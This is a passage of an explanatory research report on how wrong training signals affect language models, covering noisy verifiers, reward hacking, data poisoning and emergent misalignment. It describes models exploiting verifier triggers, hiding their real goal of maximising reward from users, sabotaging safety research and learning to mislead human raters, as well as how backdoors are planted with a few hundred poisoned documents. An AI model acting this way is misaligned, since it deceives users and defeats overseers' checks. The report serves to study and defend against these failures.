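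### How often verifiers are wrong

Outside such experiments, wrong rewards usually come from verifiers that developers believe to be accurate. Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates, including these:

| Verifier and test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

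A fixed rule mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, for example because it doesn't recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. In one audit of 226,000 answers that a rule had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Language models used as judges more often accept wrong answers, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Isolated symbols and stock openings raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Not every trained judge is lenient, as the third row of the table shows. Reward models based on human ratings add the raters' errors.

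Tests for computer programs also tend to be lenient, because they check only some of the ways a program can fail. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an attacker who could try repeatedly found a repair known to be wrong that still passed the tests.

Researchers measure nearly all these rates on a fixed set of answers, but during training the answers change as the model learns. One verifier correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

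### Correcting for known error rates

Developers who know a verifier's error rates can adjust for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ₀ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ₁, regardless of what the answers contain. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ₁ and a wrong one ρ₀, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. If both rates equal η, the gap is 1 − 2η, the same factor that determined how much data Angluin and Laird's learner needed.

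Their first method, the backward correction, replaces each mark with

corrected reward = (mark − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.3, a mark of 1 becomes 1.5 and a mark of 0 becomes about −0.17. The verifier accepts a right answer 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1. The average reward for a wrong answer is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0. Individual rewards vary more as the total error rate approaches 1, because the formula divides by a smaller number.

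The forward correction needs only ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones a weight of ρ₁ − 1, which are 0.3 and −0.7 in this example. Right answers then have an average weight of zero (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0) and wrong answers have an average weight of −0.6, so the model improves by making wrong answers less likely. Developers can estimate ρ₁ during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier.

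Both corrections have to bypass GRPO's usual normalisation, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would cancel any rescaling of the rewards.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% in a test where the verifier's false rejections depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule alone. But when Zhu and Kang used a model's own mistakes as labels, the forward correction failed even though it had the true error rates, which are averages and don't identify the questions with wrong labels.

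Yang and colleagues try to correct the wrong labels. They noticed that early in training, a model's accuracy improves about equally on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, because what it learns from the correct labels carries over to the mislabelled questions. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled questions falls behind. So after an initial period, they replace a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and the model has been giving it more often.

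In tests where 10 to 90% of the labels were wrong, the method raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks by 3.6 to 3.9 points. It depends on the model's prior knowledge, since the supporting proof assumes that the model initially gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong label. If the answer key contains an error that the model also makes, the method can't correct it. If only the model is mistaken, the method could replace a correct label with a wrong one.

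### How much noise can training tolerate?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, each of which had to pass three tests. For each group of answers, they reversed all the test results with a chosen probability. The model trained without reversals scored 89.0 out of 100. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

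Yang and colleagues found much larger losses. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 mathematics problems, replacing some of the labels with inactive ones, which are strings the model was unlikely ever to produce. Its average score was 44.5% with 10% wrong labels, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%, although inactive labels could hardly have misled it.

The results probably differ partly because the errors persisted in one study but not the other. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a problem with reversed marks on one pass would usually have correct marks on the next. Yang and colleagues' inactive labels stayed wrong. When half the labels were replaced, the model could learn from only 400 of its 800 problems unless the method corrected the others. The studies also differed in model, task and training length, which may have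 contributed to the contrast.

How errors are distributed within a group also matters. Reversing all four marks in the Celsius example changes the advantages from +1, +1, −1, −1 to −1, −1, +1, +1. If this happens 20% of the time, the average push on a right answer is still 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. If all four answers are right, reversing all the marks has no effect, because they remain equal, but reversing only one mark gives that right answer an advantage of −1.73. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments with 10% noise, reversing whole groups gave a final score of 88.3, close to the 88.4 without noise, while reversing individual test results lowered it to 85.2. Most of these comparisons use only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

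### Errors that a model can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested consistent errors directly. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding one kind of error at a time to a perfect verifier. Moderate random noise mostly delayed learning. A rule that rejected right answers containing a common mathematical formatting mark also mostly delayed learning, because the model stopped using the mark and then learned normally. Gupta and Joshi report that a model learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected right answers in English.

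False positives that followed a pattern did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and continued to do mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving once nearly every answer earned the full reward. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when the marks were correct. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write code it couldn't run and then make up the result.

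Shao and colleagues had also rewarded their models for writing "python", which made Qwen2.5-Math better at mathematics. That model already used code well, whereas in the arithmetic experiment the code replaced a method that worked. The same wrong reward can therefore help or ruin a model, depending on the behaviour that comes with the rewarded feature.

The verifier's initial error rate doesn't predict which will happen. A trigger for false positives that is rare in the model's early answers can still cause a collapse once training makes it common. Egashira and colleagues also found that a verifier that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but only stopped progress early. The outcome depended more on the product of how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much extra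 reward the trigger brought. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Models also learn to exploit such errors in ordinary verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge tended to approve stock openings, and 94% of the model's outputs ended up as the phrase "Thought Process:". Occasional correct marks don't easily undo this. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a perfect verifier at every tenth step was enough to rescue a model that had stopped improving, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

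### Does randomness explain the disagreement?

Gupta and Joshi argue that sorting the studies by type of error resolves most of their apparent contradictions. The studies that found noise tolerable had mostly reversed rewards at random, while those that found it destructive had used a model's own mistakes or errors it could exploit. For example, Lv and colleagues randomly reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without noise. Zhu and Kang took wrong labels from a model's own errors. These labels lowered scores by 1.5 points on average when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

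The distinction explains the sharpest contrast, between random flips that slow training down and a single trigger word that destroys it, but it doesn't explain every result. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of rewards at random, although 70% were still correct. In work by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model and apparently also on training without clipping.

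Consistent errors are not always harmful either. In one study, program tests that regularly accepted wrong solutions inflated the training reward by eight points without changing accuracy on new problems. A better predictor of harm is whether the model can earn more reward by triggering the error more often. It can't do this with random flips, and it has no reason to trigger false negatives, which it can sometimes learn to avoid. With written labels, by contrast, learning a predictable error, such as the baking teacher's fan-oven rule, reduces the training loss whatever the error's direction.

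The evidence for this account is narrow. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments and applied it to studies that weren't designed to test it. They reviewed 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of these used one from the Qwen family, whose unusual response to wrong rewards remains unexplained.

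## Experiments with deliberately poisoned training data

Most wrong rewards come from verifiers that their developers want to be accurate, whereas a data poisoner wants a model to learn something harmful without the developers noticing. Gradient training doesn't record who supplied a label, so poisoning differs from honest error mainly in how many false labels there are, where they appear and who can check them.

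### Strangers and supervisors

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples. The attacker might edit public web pages that developers later collect for pretraining, or infiltrate the contractors who write finetuning examples. The altered share of the data is usually tiny. The paper cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common pretraining collection. A trusted teacher, by contrast, may supply every label on a subject, as the baking teacher did for fan ovens.

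| | Typical poisoner | Trusted teacher with false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | A stranger, through public text | The developers, or their raters, experts or verifiers |
| How much of it they control | A tiny share | Up to all the labels on a subject |
| Aim | To deceive, unnoticed | Usually none, since most teachers believe their labels |
| When the effect appears | Often only after a trigger | Whenever the subject comes up |
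| Main defences | Filtering the data, searching for triggers, further training on clean data | Checking labels against a source that doesn't depend on the teacher |

The two columns overlap. A contractor who sabotages finetuning examples poisons the data deliberately, but the training procedure treats his examples like those of any other trusted teacher.

### Why outlier filters miss the supervisor

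Suppose a stranger adds 20 recipes with the wrong oven temperature, 450°F, to 2,000 with the correct one, 350°F. A filter that compares each recipe with similar ones can flag the 20, because 99% of the data contradict them. But if a supervisor has labeled all 2,000 recipes 450°F, the filter finds nothing unusual. If a colleague then adds 20 recipes with the correct temperature, the filter removes those.

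Comparing style or origin doesn't help much either. A stranger's poisoned text may stand out because it comes from an odd website or repeats the same phrases, but the supervisor's false labels have the same format and source as her correct ones. Developers may also use her work to decide what normal data look like. To find her mistake, they need evidence that she didn't produce, such as a test bake.

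A careful stranger can still get past a filter. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) points out that existing filters target spam and toxic text and aren't designed to recognise a plausible contradiction of an established fact. On an obscure subject, the stranger's documents might even outnumber the true ones, which would put him in the supervisor's position. Filters therefore work better against a stranger than against a supervisor, but the difference is one of degree. Souly and colleagues leave testing such defences to future work.

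### Planted triggers

Many poisoning experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues tested whether planting a backdoor gets harder as models grow. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of it. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) by more than 50.

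The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The pattern held for other behaviours. In one test, the researchers resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. In another test, they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

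A likely reason is that the trigger phrase almost never appears in clean text, so adding more clean documents gives the model little evidence of what should normally follow the phrase and does little to contradict the poisoned examples. Still, when Souly and colleagues continued training the German-switching models on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

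Kearns and Li's limit on malicious errors depends on the adversary's share of the data, but it doesn't conflict with these results because it concerns a learner's average error. A model that fails only after a phrase that hardly anyone uses has a very low average error, even though an attacker can use the phrase to make it fail at any time.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because an attacker has more places to insert the same number of documents. They didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), training models of up to 7 billion parameters and then finetuning them for helpfulness and safety. A gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned, but a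 backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not survive when 0.1% was poisoned.

### Changed beliefs

Ordinary text repeatedly states the true capital of France, so a false claim about it faces much more competing text than a trigger does. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how many it would take to change a belief. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents per claim, though they were finetuning models that had already finished pretraining.

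Zhang and colleagues tested one attack that had no trigger. They wrote conversations in which an assistant always favoured one product over another, or always got a factual comparison wrong, and made these 0.1% of the pretraining data. They counted the attack as successful if the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one on questions it hadn't seen in training. The effect persisted after finetuning. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is smaller than California and gave false areas for both. Because it needs no trigger, such an attack can affect anyone who asks about the subject. But the test questions were much like those in the poisoned conversations, so the test can't show whether the model would rely on the false comparison elsewhere, for instance when planning a drive across Texas.

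Alber, Oermann and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, by adding medical misinformation that a language model had written. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%, according to their paper as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. That took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. The increase doesn't establish what the model believes, but the advice could harm a patient who follows it either way.

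NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital system, reports that standard medical benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models. Benchmarks cover a broad range of medicine, so a model can be wrong about one vaccine and lose few points. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a medical review, concludes that developers shouldn't use benchmark performance alone as their main evidence of safety.

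Alber and colleagues therefore checked the models' answers instead of their training data. They compared each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. A check that rejected every answer would catch 100%, so the figure has to be read alongside the rate of false alarms. The method could catch falsehoods learned from a trusted teacher as well as from a stranger, provided that the people who built the graph don't share the teacher's misconception.

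### Repeating a falsehood about a familiar fact

People tend to find a statement more believable after hearing it repeatedly, even if they know better. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Churina and colleagues tested for something similar in language models. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a plausible false version, such as Marseille as the capital of France, or "ball" as the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit. The text stated both versions confidently, in the style of news stories, encyclopaedia entries, academic papers and social media posts. The researchers varied the share of the text that gave the false version.

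They define a belief as a preference between the two answers:

preference = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Marseille" 3%, its preference is ln(0.60/0.03), or about 3.0. If training changes these to 5% and 50%, the preference becomes −2.3 and the belief has flipped. The researchers also sorted the models' written answers into true, false and ambiguous, and estimated the preference at each layer of the network. The last column of this table gives the average near the final layer:

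| Share of text giving the false version | Written answers that were false | Average preference in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | Over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | Over 55% | −7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but its detailed results support this only for the two highest shares. When true and false versions were equally common, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time. In Krestnikov's experiments, models trained from scratch on an equal mix of truth and a consistent falsehood divided their probability about evenly between the two. The measures differ, but prior knowledge seems to have partly protected the Qwen models until the falsehood greatly outnumbered the truth.

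Ambiguous answers didn't become more common as the falsehoods did. The models mostly switched from one answer to another, whereas a careful reader who met so many contradictions might have become less sure of both. The change was often sudden. When all the text was false, preferences began to shift noticeably after about 1,000 training steps, or 100,000 tokens.

At high shares of poisoned data, the largest model gave the most false answers, about 64%. Churina and colleagues also report that common facts flipped more easily than specialised ones, which would be surprising if a strong prior protects a belief. Their main example is that the cheetah is the fastest animal, but they also rank the cheetah question among the most reliable, so the pattern is hard to interpret.

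To see whether the change could be undone, the researchers copied activations from a clean version of the model into the poisoned one. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. The copied activations may have contained the true answer, so this shows that the rest of the poisoned network could still use that answer, but not whether the network had retained it.

These models learned only from the 52 facts and their rivals. In a realistic update, other text would mention Paris as the seat of the French government, or describe a puck sliding across the ice. The experiment therefore resembles a trusted teacher supplying all the new material on a subject more than a stranger adding a few pages. Because the corpus stayed the same size, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of false statements from that of their share.

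### Wrong answers that spread

Wrong answers in one subject can also change how a model behaves in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned language models to write computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice and expressed disturbing views on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and later work produced it by training models on bad medical advice, bad financial advice and incorrect mathematics.

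In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training also makes models dishonest. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on normal, subtly bad or severely bad answers about code, mathematics and medicine, and tested its honesty under pressure with parts of Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark. On factual questions, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on normal mathematics answers and 34.3 after training on wrong ones. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On the disinformation part, training on insecure code cut the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it.

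A second benchmark, DeceptionBench, compares the model's written reasoning with its final answer. A model counts as deceptive if, for example, its reasoning recognises that an advertisement is misleading and its answer recommends the advertisement anyway. Before finetuning, Llama was deceptive in 26.9% of cases. Afterwards the percentages were:

| Subject of the finetuning data | Normal answers | Subtly bad | Severely bad |
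|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| Mathematics | 24.0 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Medicine | 22.2 | 29.4 | 34.5 |

Finetuning on bad answers always gave worse results than finetuning on normal ones, though the difference was sometimes tiny. Finetuning on severely insecure code made the model no more deceptive than before.

Hu and colleagues then mixed bad medical answers into ordinary instruction data. With 1% bad answers, or about 100 for every 10,000 normal ones, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% from the untrained model's, while Llama's fell by only 8%. On DeceptionBench, Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.9% with no bad answers to 22.8% with 2% and 26.3% with 20%. Llama's rate showed no clear trend. It was lower with 5% bad answers than with none, and lower with 50% than with 30%. So a small share of false answers can make some models less honest, but 1% isn't a general threshold.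 Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

They also simulated a trusted but biased source of feedback. Language models played people seeking help from an AI therapist, such as an office worker with a history of alcoholism who wanted to go on a binge. Benign users wanted sound help, while biased users preferred to hear that their impulse was fine. The simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers finetuned Llama on the highest-rated ones. Its deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% with 10% biased users, 28.8% with 20% and 36.5% with 100%. Hu and colleagues emphasise the 10% result, but that increase is small, and the rate was lower with 20% biased users. They acknowledge that real users might behave differently.

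### What kind of speaker gives such answers?

Owain Evans, who worked on the original study and directs the research group TruthfulAI, gave his leading explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A chatbot generates the words of a character, normally a helpful assistant. When training shows that character giving bad answers, the model has to produce a character who would give them. A generally malicious character is more familiar than one who is malicious about Python code but decent about everything else, which would be very strange and hardly appears in the pretraining text.

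A Bayesian calculation with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose the model initially assigns a 98.9% probability to the assistant being helpful, 1% to it being bad in general, and 0.1% to it being bad only about medicine. A helpful assistant gives a wrong medical answer 1% of the time, and each of the other two does so half the time. After four wrong medical answers, the helpful assistant is practically ruled out, and the generally bad one has a probability of 91%. Both kinds of bad assistant give wrong medical answers at the same rate, so their original ratio of ten to one remains.

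Good answers on other subjects can reverse this ratio. If the generally bad assistant answers well half the time outside medicine and the narrowly bad one does so 99% of the time, eight good answers outside medicine raise the probability that the assistant is narrowly bad to 96%. Similarly, the models that Hofstätter and colleagues trained with a biased judge limited their false answers to fruit only when the training also covered other subjects.

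Some of the evidence for this explanation comes from models' written reasoning. When OpenAI repeated the work on insecure code, a model sometimes wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". In another experiment, Evans and his colleagues finetuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details, such as favourite foods and composers, that together fitted Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the training data. They found similar effects with US presidents, including early ones about whom there is much less text.

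The Hitler experiment shows that a model can infer a speaker from scattered clues and then behave like him in new situations. It doesn't prove that training on wrong medical answers works the same way. Researchers have also found activation patterns that correspond to traits such as maliciousness, and can strengthen or weaken a trait by adjusting its pattern. This fits the idea that the training changes the model's character, but Evans told Qureshi that he doesn't have a full explanation. Networks can learn narrow behaviours, and it isn't clear why they so often learn broad ones instead.

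If the explanation is right, the apparent motive behind a false label matters as well as its content. The same wrong sentence from an expert could teach a model different things depending on whether other evidence suggests the expert is honestly mistaken or malicious. The documents about 450°F cakes describe a world where everyone sincerely believes the claim, which might be why they can change a belief without making the assistant malicious. No experiment described here has directly compared honest and malicious sources of the same false claim.

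### Remedies and hidden triggers

Evans's team tried three remedies. They mixed good examples with the bad ones, gave the misaligned model further training on good behaviour, and added prompts that gave an innocent explanation for the bad answers. With each remedy, the models seemed almost entirely normal in standard tests, but they often misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the original training data.

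In one experiment, researchers trained a model on recipes that included something harmful if they contained fish or seafood and were otherwise normal. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. Because the good recipes had taught the model when to behave well, it was left with a trigger that nobody had planted. Someone on a fishing trip could set off this trigger by accident, whereas a backdoor planted by a stranger usually depends on a phrase that ordinary users never type.

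Hu and colleagues recommend filtering out the bad examples before training, which would avoid the problem, though they didn't test it. Somebody has to recognise the examples as bad, however, and no single detail about Hitler's tastes would have failed a safety check. In another experiment Evans described, a model trained to favour owls generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed anything associated with owls. A second model trained on the numbers also came to favour owls, most strongly when both models were built from the same base model. A teacher can therefore pass on a trait through labels that contain nothing false.

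Researchers can catch some cases by reading a model's reasoning. One Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that it would tell the user something more acceptable. The same training led it to try to sabotage safety research when researchers used it on a real codebase. Evans considers such monitoring useful for current models but warns that these models don't always reveal themselves this way.

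Evans and others are also training language models to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. These tools have recovered information a model was hiding, but they have also made up explanations. Evans thinks they may be able to detect when a backdoor is active, but he is less hopeful that they can find a dormant one or identify its trigger.

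## How often human feedback is wrong, and what training on it does

Developers who train chatbots on ordinary human feedback don't know how many of the labels are false, unlike the researchers in the poisoning experiments, who planted the false labels themselves. Developers can measure how often raters disagree or recheck a sample of the labels, but neither gives them the error rate directly.

### How often raters disagree

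Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual ratings behind two public datasets of paired chatbot replies. The datasets' creators had previously released only the combined verdicts. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people rated each pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. These figures leave out pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference.

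*TaP* (2025) reports pairwise agreement of nearly 80% among three doctoral students who labelled 300 pairs of replies. The paper presents this as better than a comparison range of 60 to 75%.

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, while choosing at random would have given about 50%. The researchers then tested models only on pairs where a rater had called one reply "much better", because those choices were more consistent.

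Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of these choices don't express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer a question they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. A rater with no preference between two greetings still has to click on one. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much a label can depend on who rates it, but not that the remaining raters were right.

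### Why disagreement isn't error

Raters can disagree without anyone being wrong. One request in MultiPref asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. People who prefer different lengths will choose differently. Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in a sample of reply pairs. Length contributed to 38% of cases from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2, while factual and other errors in the replies contributed to only 14% and 24%.

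Raters can also be wrong without disagreeing, if they share a misconception. When a pair has a right answer, one of two raters who disagree must be wrong, so 20% disagreement implies an average error rate of at least 10%. If raters make mistakes independently at a rate e, they disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e), which puts e at about 11%. The true error rate could be higher, because raters could also make the same mistakes on the other 80% of pairs. In *TaP*, language models that labelled the same kind of data agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Models that learned from similar text may well share mistakes too, so their higher agreement isn't evidence that they were more accurate than the students.

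Developers often combine several ratings by majority vote, which works only if most raters tend to be right. The table shows how often the majority is right when raters judge independently:

| Raters voting | Each is right 70% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |

The last column covers questions that most people get wrong. Each additional pair of raters makes the vote less accurate, for the same reason that more labels from the baking teacher strengthened the wrong rule about fan ovens.

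A majority vote also hides disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and found that the gap between the two replies' scores was about as wide when raters had split as when they had agreed. Training on every individual rating didn't solve the problem. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each reply was better at distinguishing the disputed pairs.

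### Wrong answer keys

Errors are easier to count in test sets, because an auditor can rework each answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that about 6.7% of the answers are wrong in the key to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The errors cluster in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics.

OpenAI audited two versions of SWE-bench, the collection of software repairs, and stopped using one of them, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives increasing contamination as a reason, meaning that models had seen the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's 2026 page about the benchmark. Those faulty problems make up at least 16% of the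 whole set, even if all the problems OpenAI didn't examine are sound.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real software projects. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. Some tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had used. When developers use tests like these as rewards, the faults become verifier errors, which can slow or derail reinforcement learning.

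Audits often concentrate on questions that models get wrong, so their error rates don't apply to the whole test. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the published answers to 612 medical questions, most of which the leading models had disagreed on or all 12 models in the study had got wrong. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, still rejected 125 of them. Dropping those questions raised every model's score by two to three percentage points and hardly changed the ranking.

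As models improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes comes from errors in the answer key. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model really gets 60% of questions right, nearly all its apparent mistakes are real, but if it gets 99% right, about five in six are due to errors in the key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three public physics tests and blamed the question or the grading in 148 of them.

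Preference data have no answer key, so auditors have to check the human labels against another judge. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the human label wrong in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs from the test portion, and in 31.5% of pairs flagged by a search for suspicious labels. It judged 191 labels wrong in all, but at least two of three AI judges agreed on only 118 of these, and all three agreed on 38. The measured error rate therefore depends heavily on how strict the judge is, and some of the "errors" may be differences of taste.

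### How a preference becomes a reward

The reward model turns these choices into a score, r, for each reply. In the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one that admits uncertainty, though it offers no new measurements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that users like fluent, agreeable replies that inspire confidence, even when the replies make them less sceptical.

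If raters choose the confident wrong answer in 60% of such comparisons, the formula scores it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the cautious right answer. Using the majority vote of three raters makes this worse, because the wrong answer then wins 65% of the time and its lead grows to 0.61.

The next step trains the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, in which

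new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(βr),

and β measures how strongly training favours the reward over staying close to the original model. With a lead of 0.41, each unit of β multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5. If the model has only these two answers to choose from, the probability of the wrong one changes as follows:

| β | Model that starts at 20% | Model that starts at 0.1% |
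|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 65% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 94% | 5.5% |

Training can thus turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. The model's prior knowledge gives some protection, because training has little to amplify if the model hardly ever produces the wrong answer, but enough training pressure can overcome that protection.

Shapira and colleagues prove that when training pushes a model weakly toward high-scoring replies, a bad habit grows if the replies that show it score higher on average than those that don't. When training pushes strongly, a few bad replies with very high scores can make the habit grow even if the average score of such replies is lower. Much the same happens if developers skip this training and instead have the model write several replies and keep the one with the highest score.

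The calculation covers only what the model writes. The model may still have the information to answer correctly, as some of Hofstätter and colleagues' models did.

### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model better at its task or only more convincing. One model, based on Llama 2 7B, answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers paid people to judge outputs from before and after the models' training, and paid them more for correct judgements. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

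They trained the question-answering model with two different rewards, one from a network that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from a network trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human judgements of programs to train such a network for them. They had noticed that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

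| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

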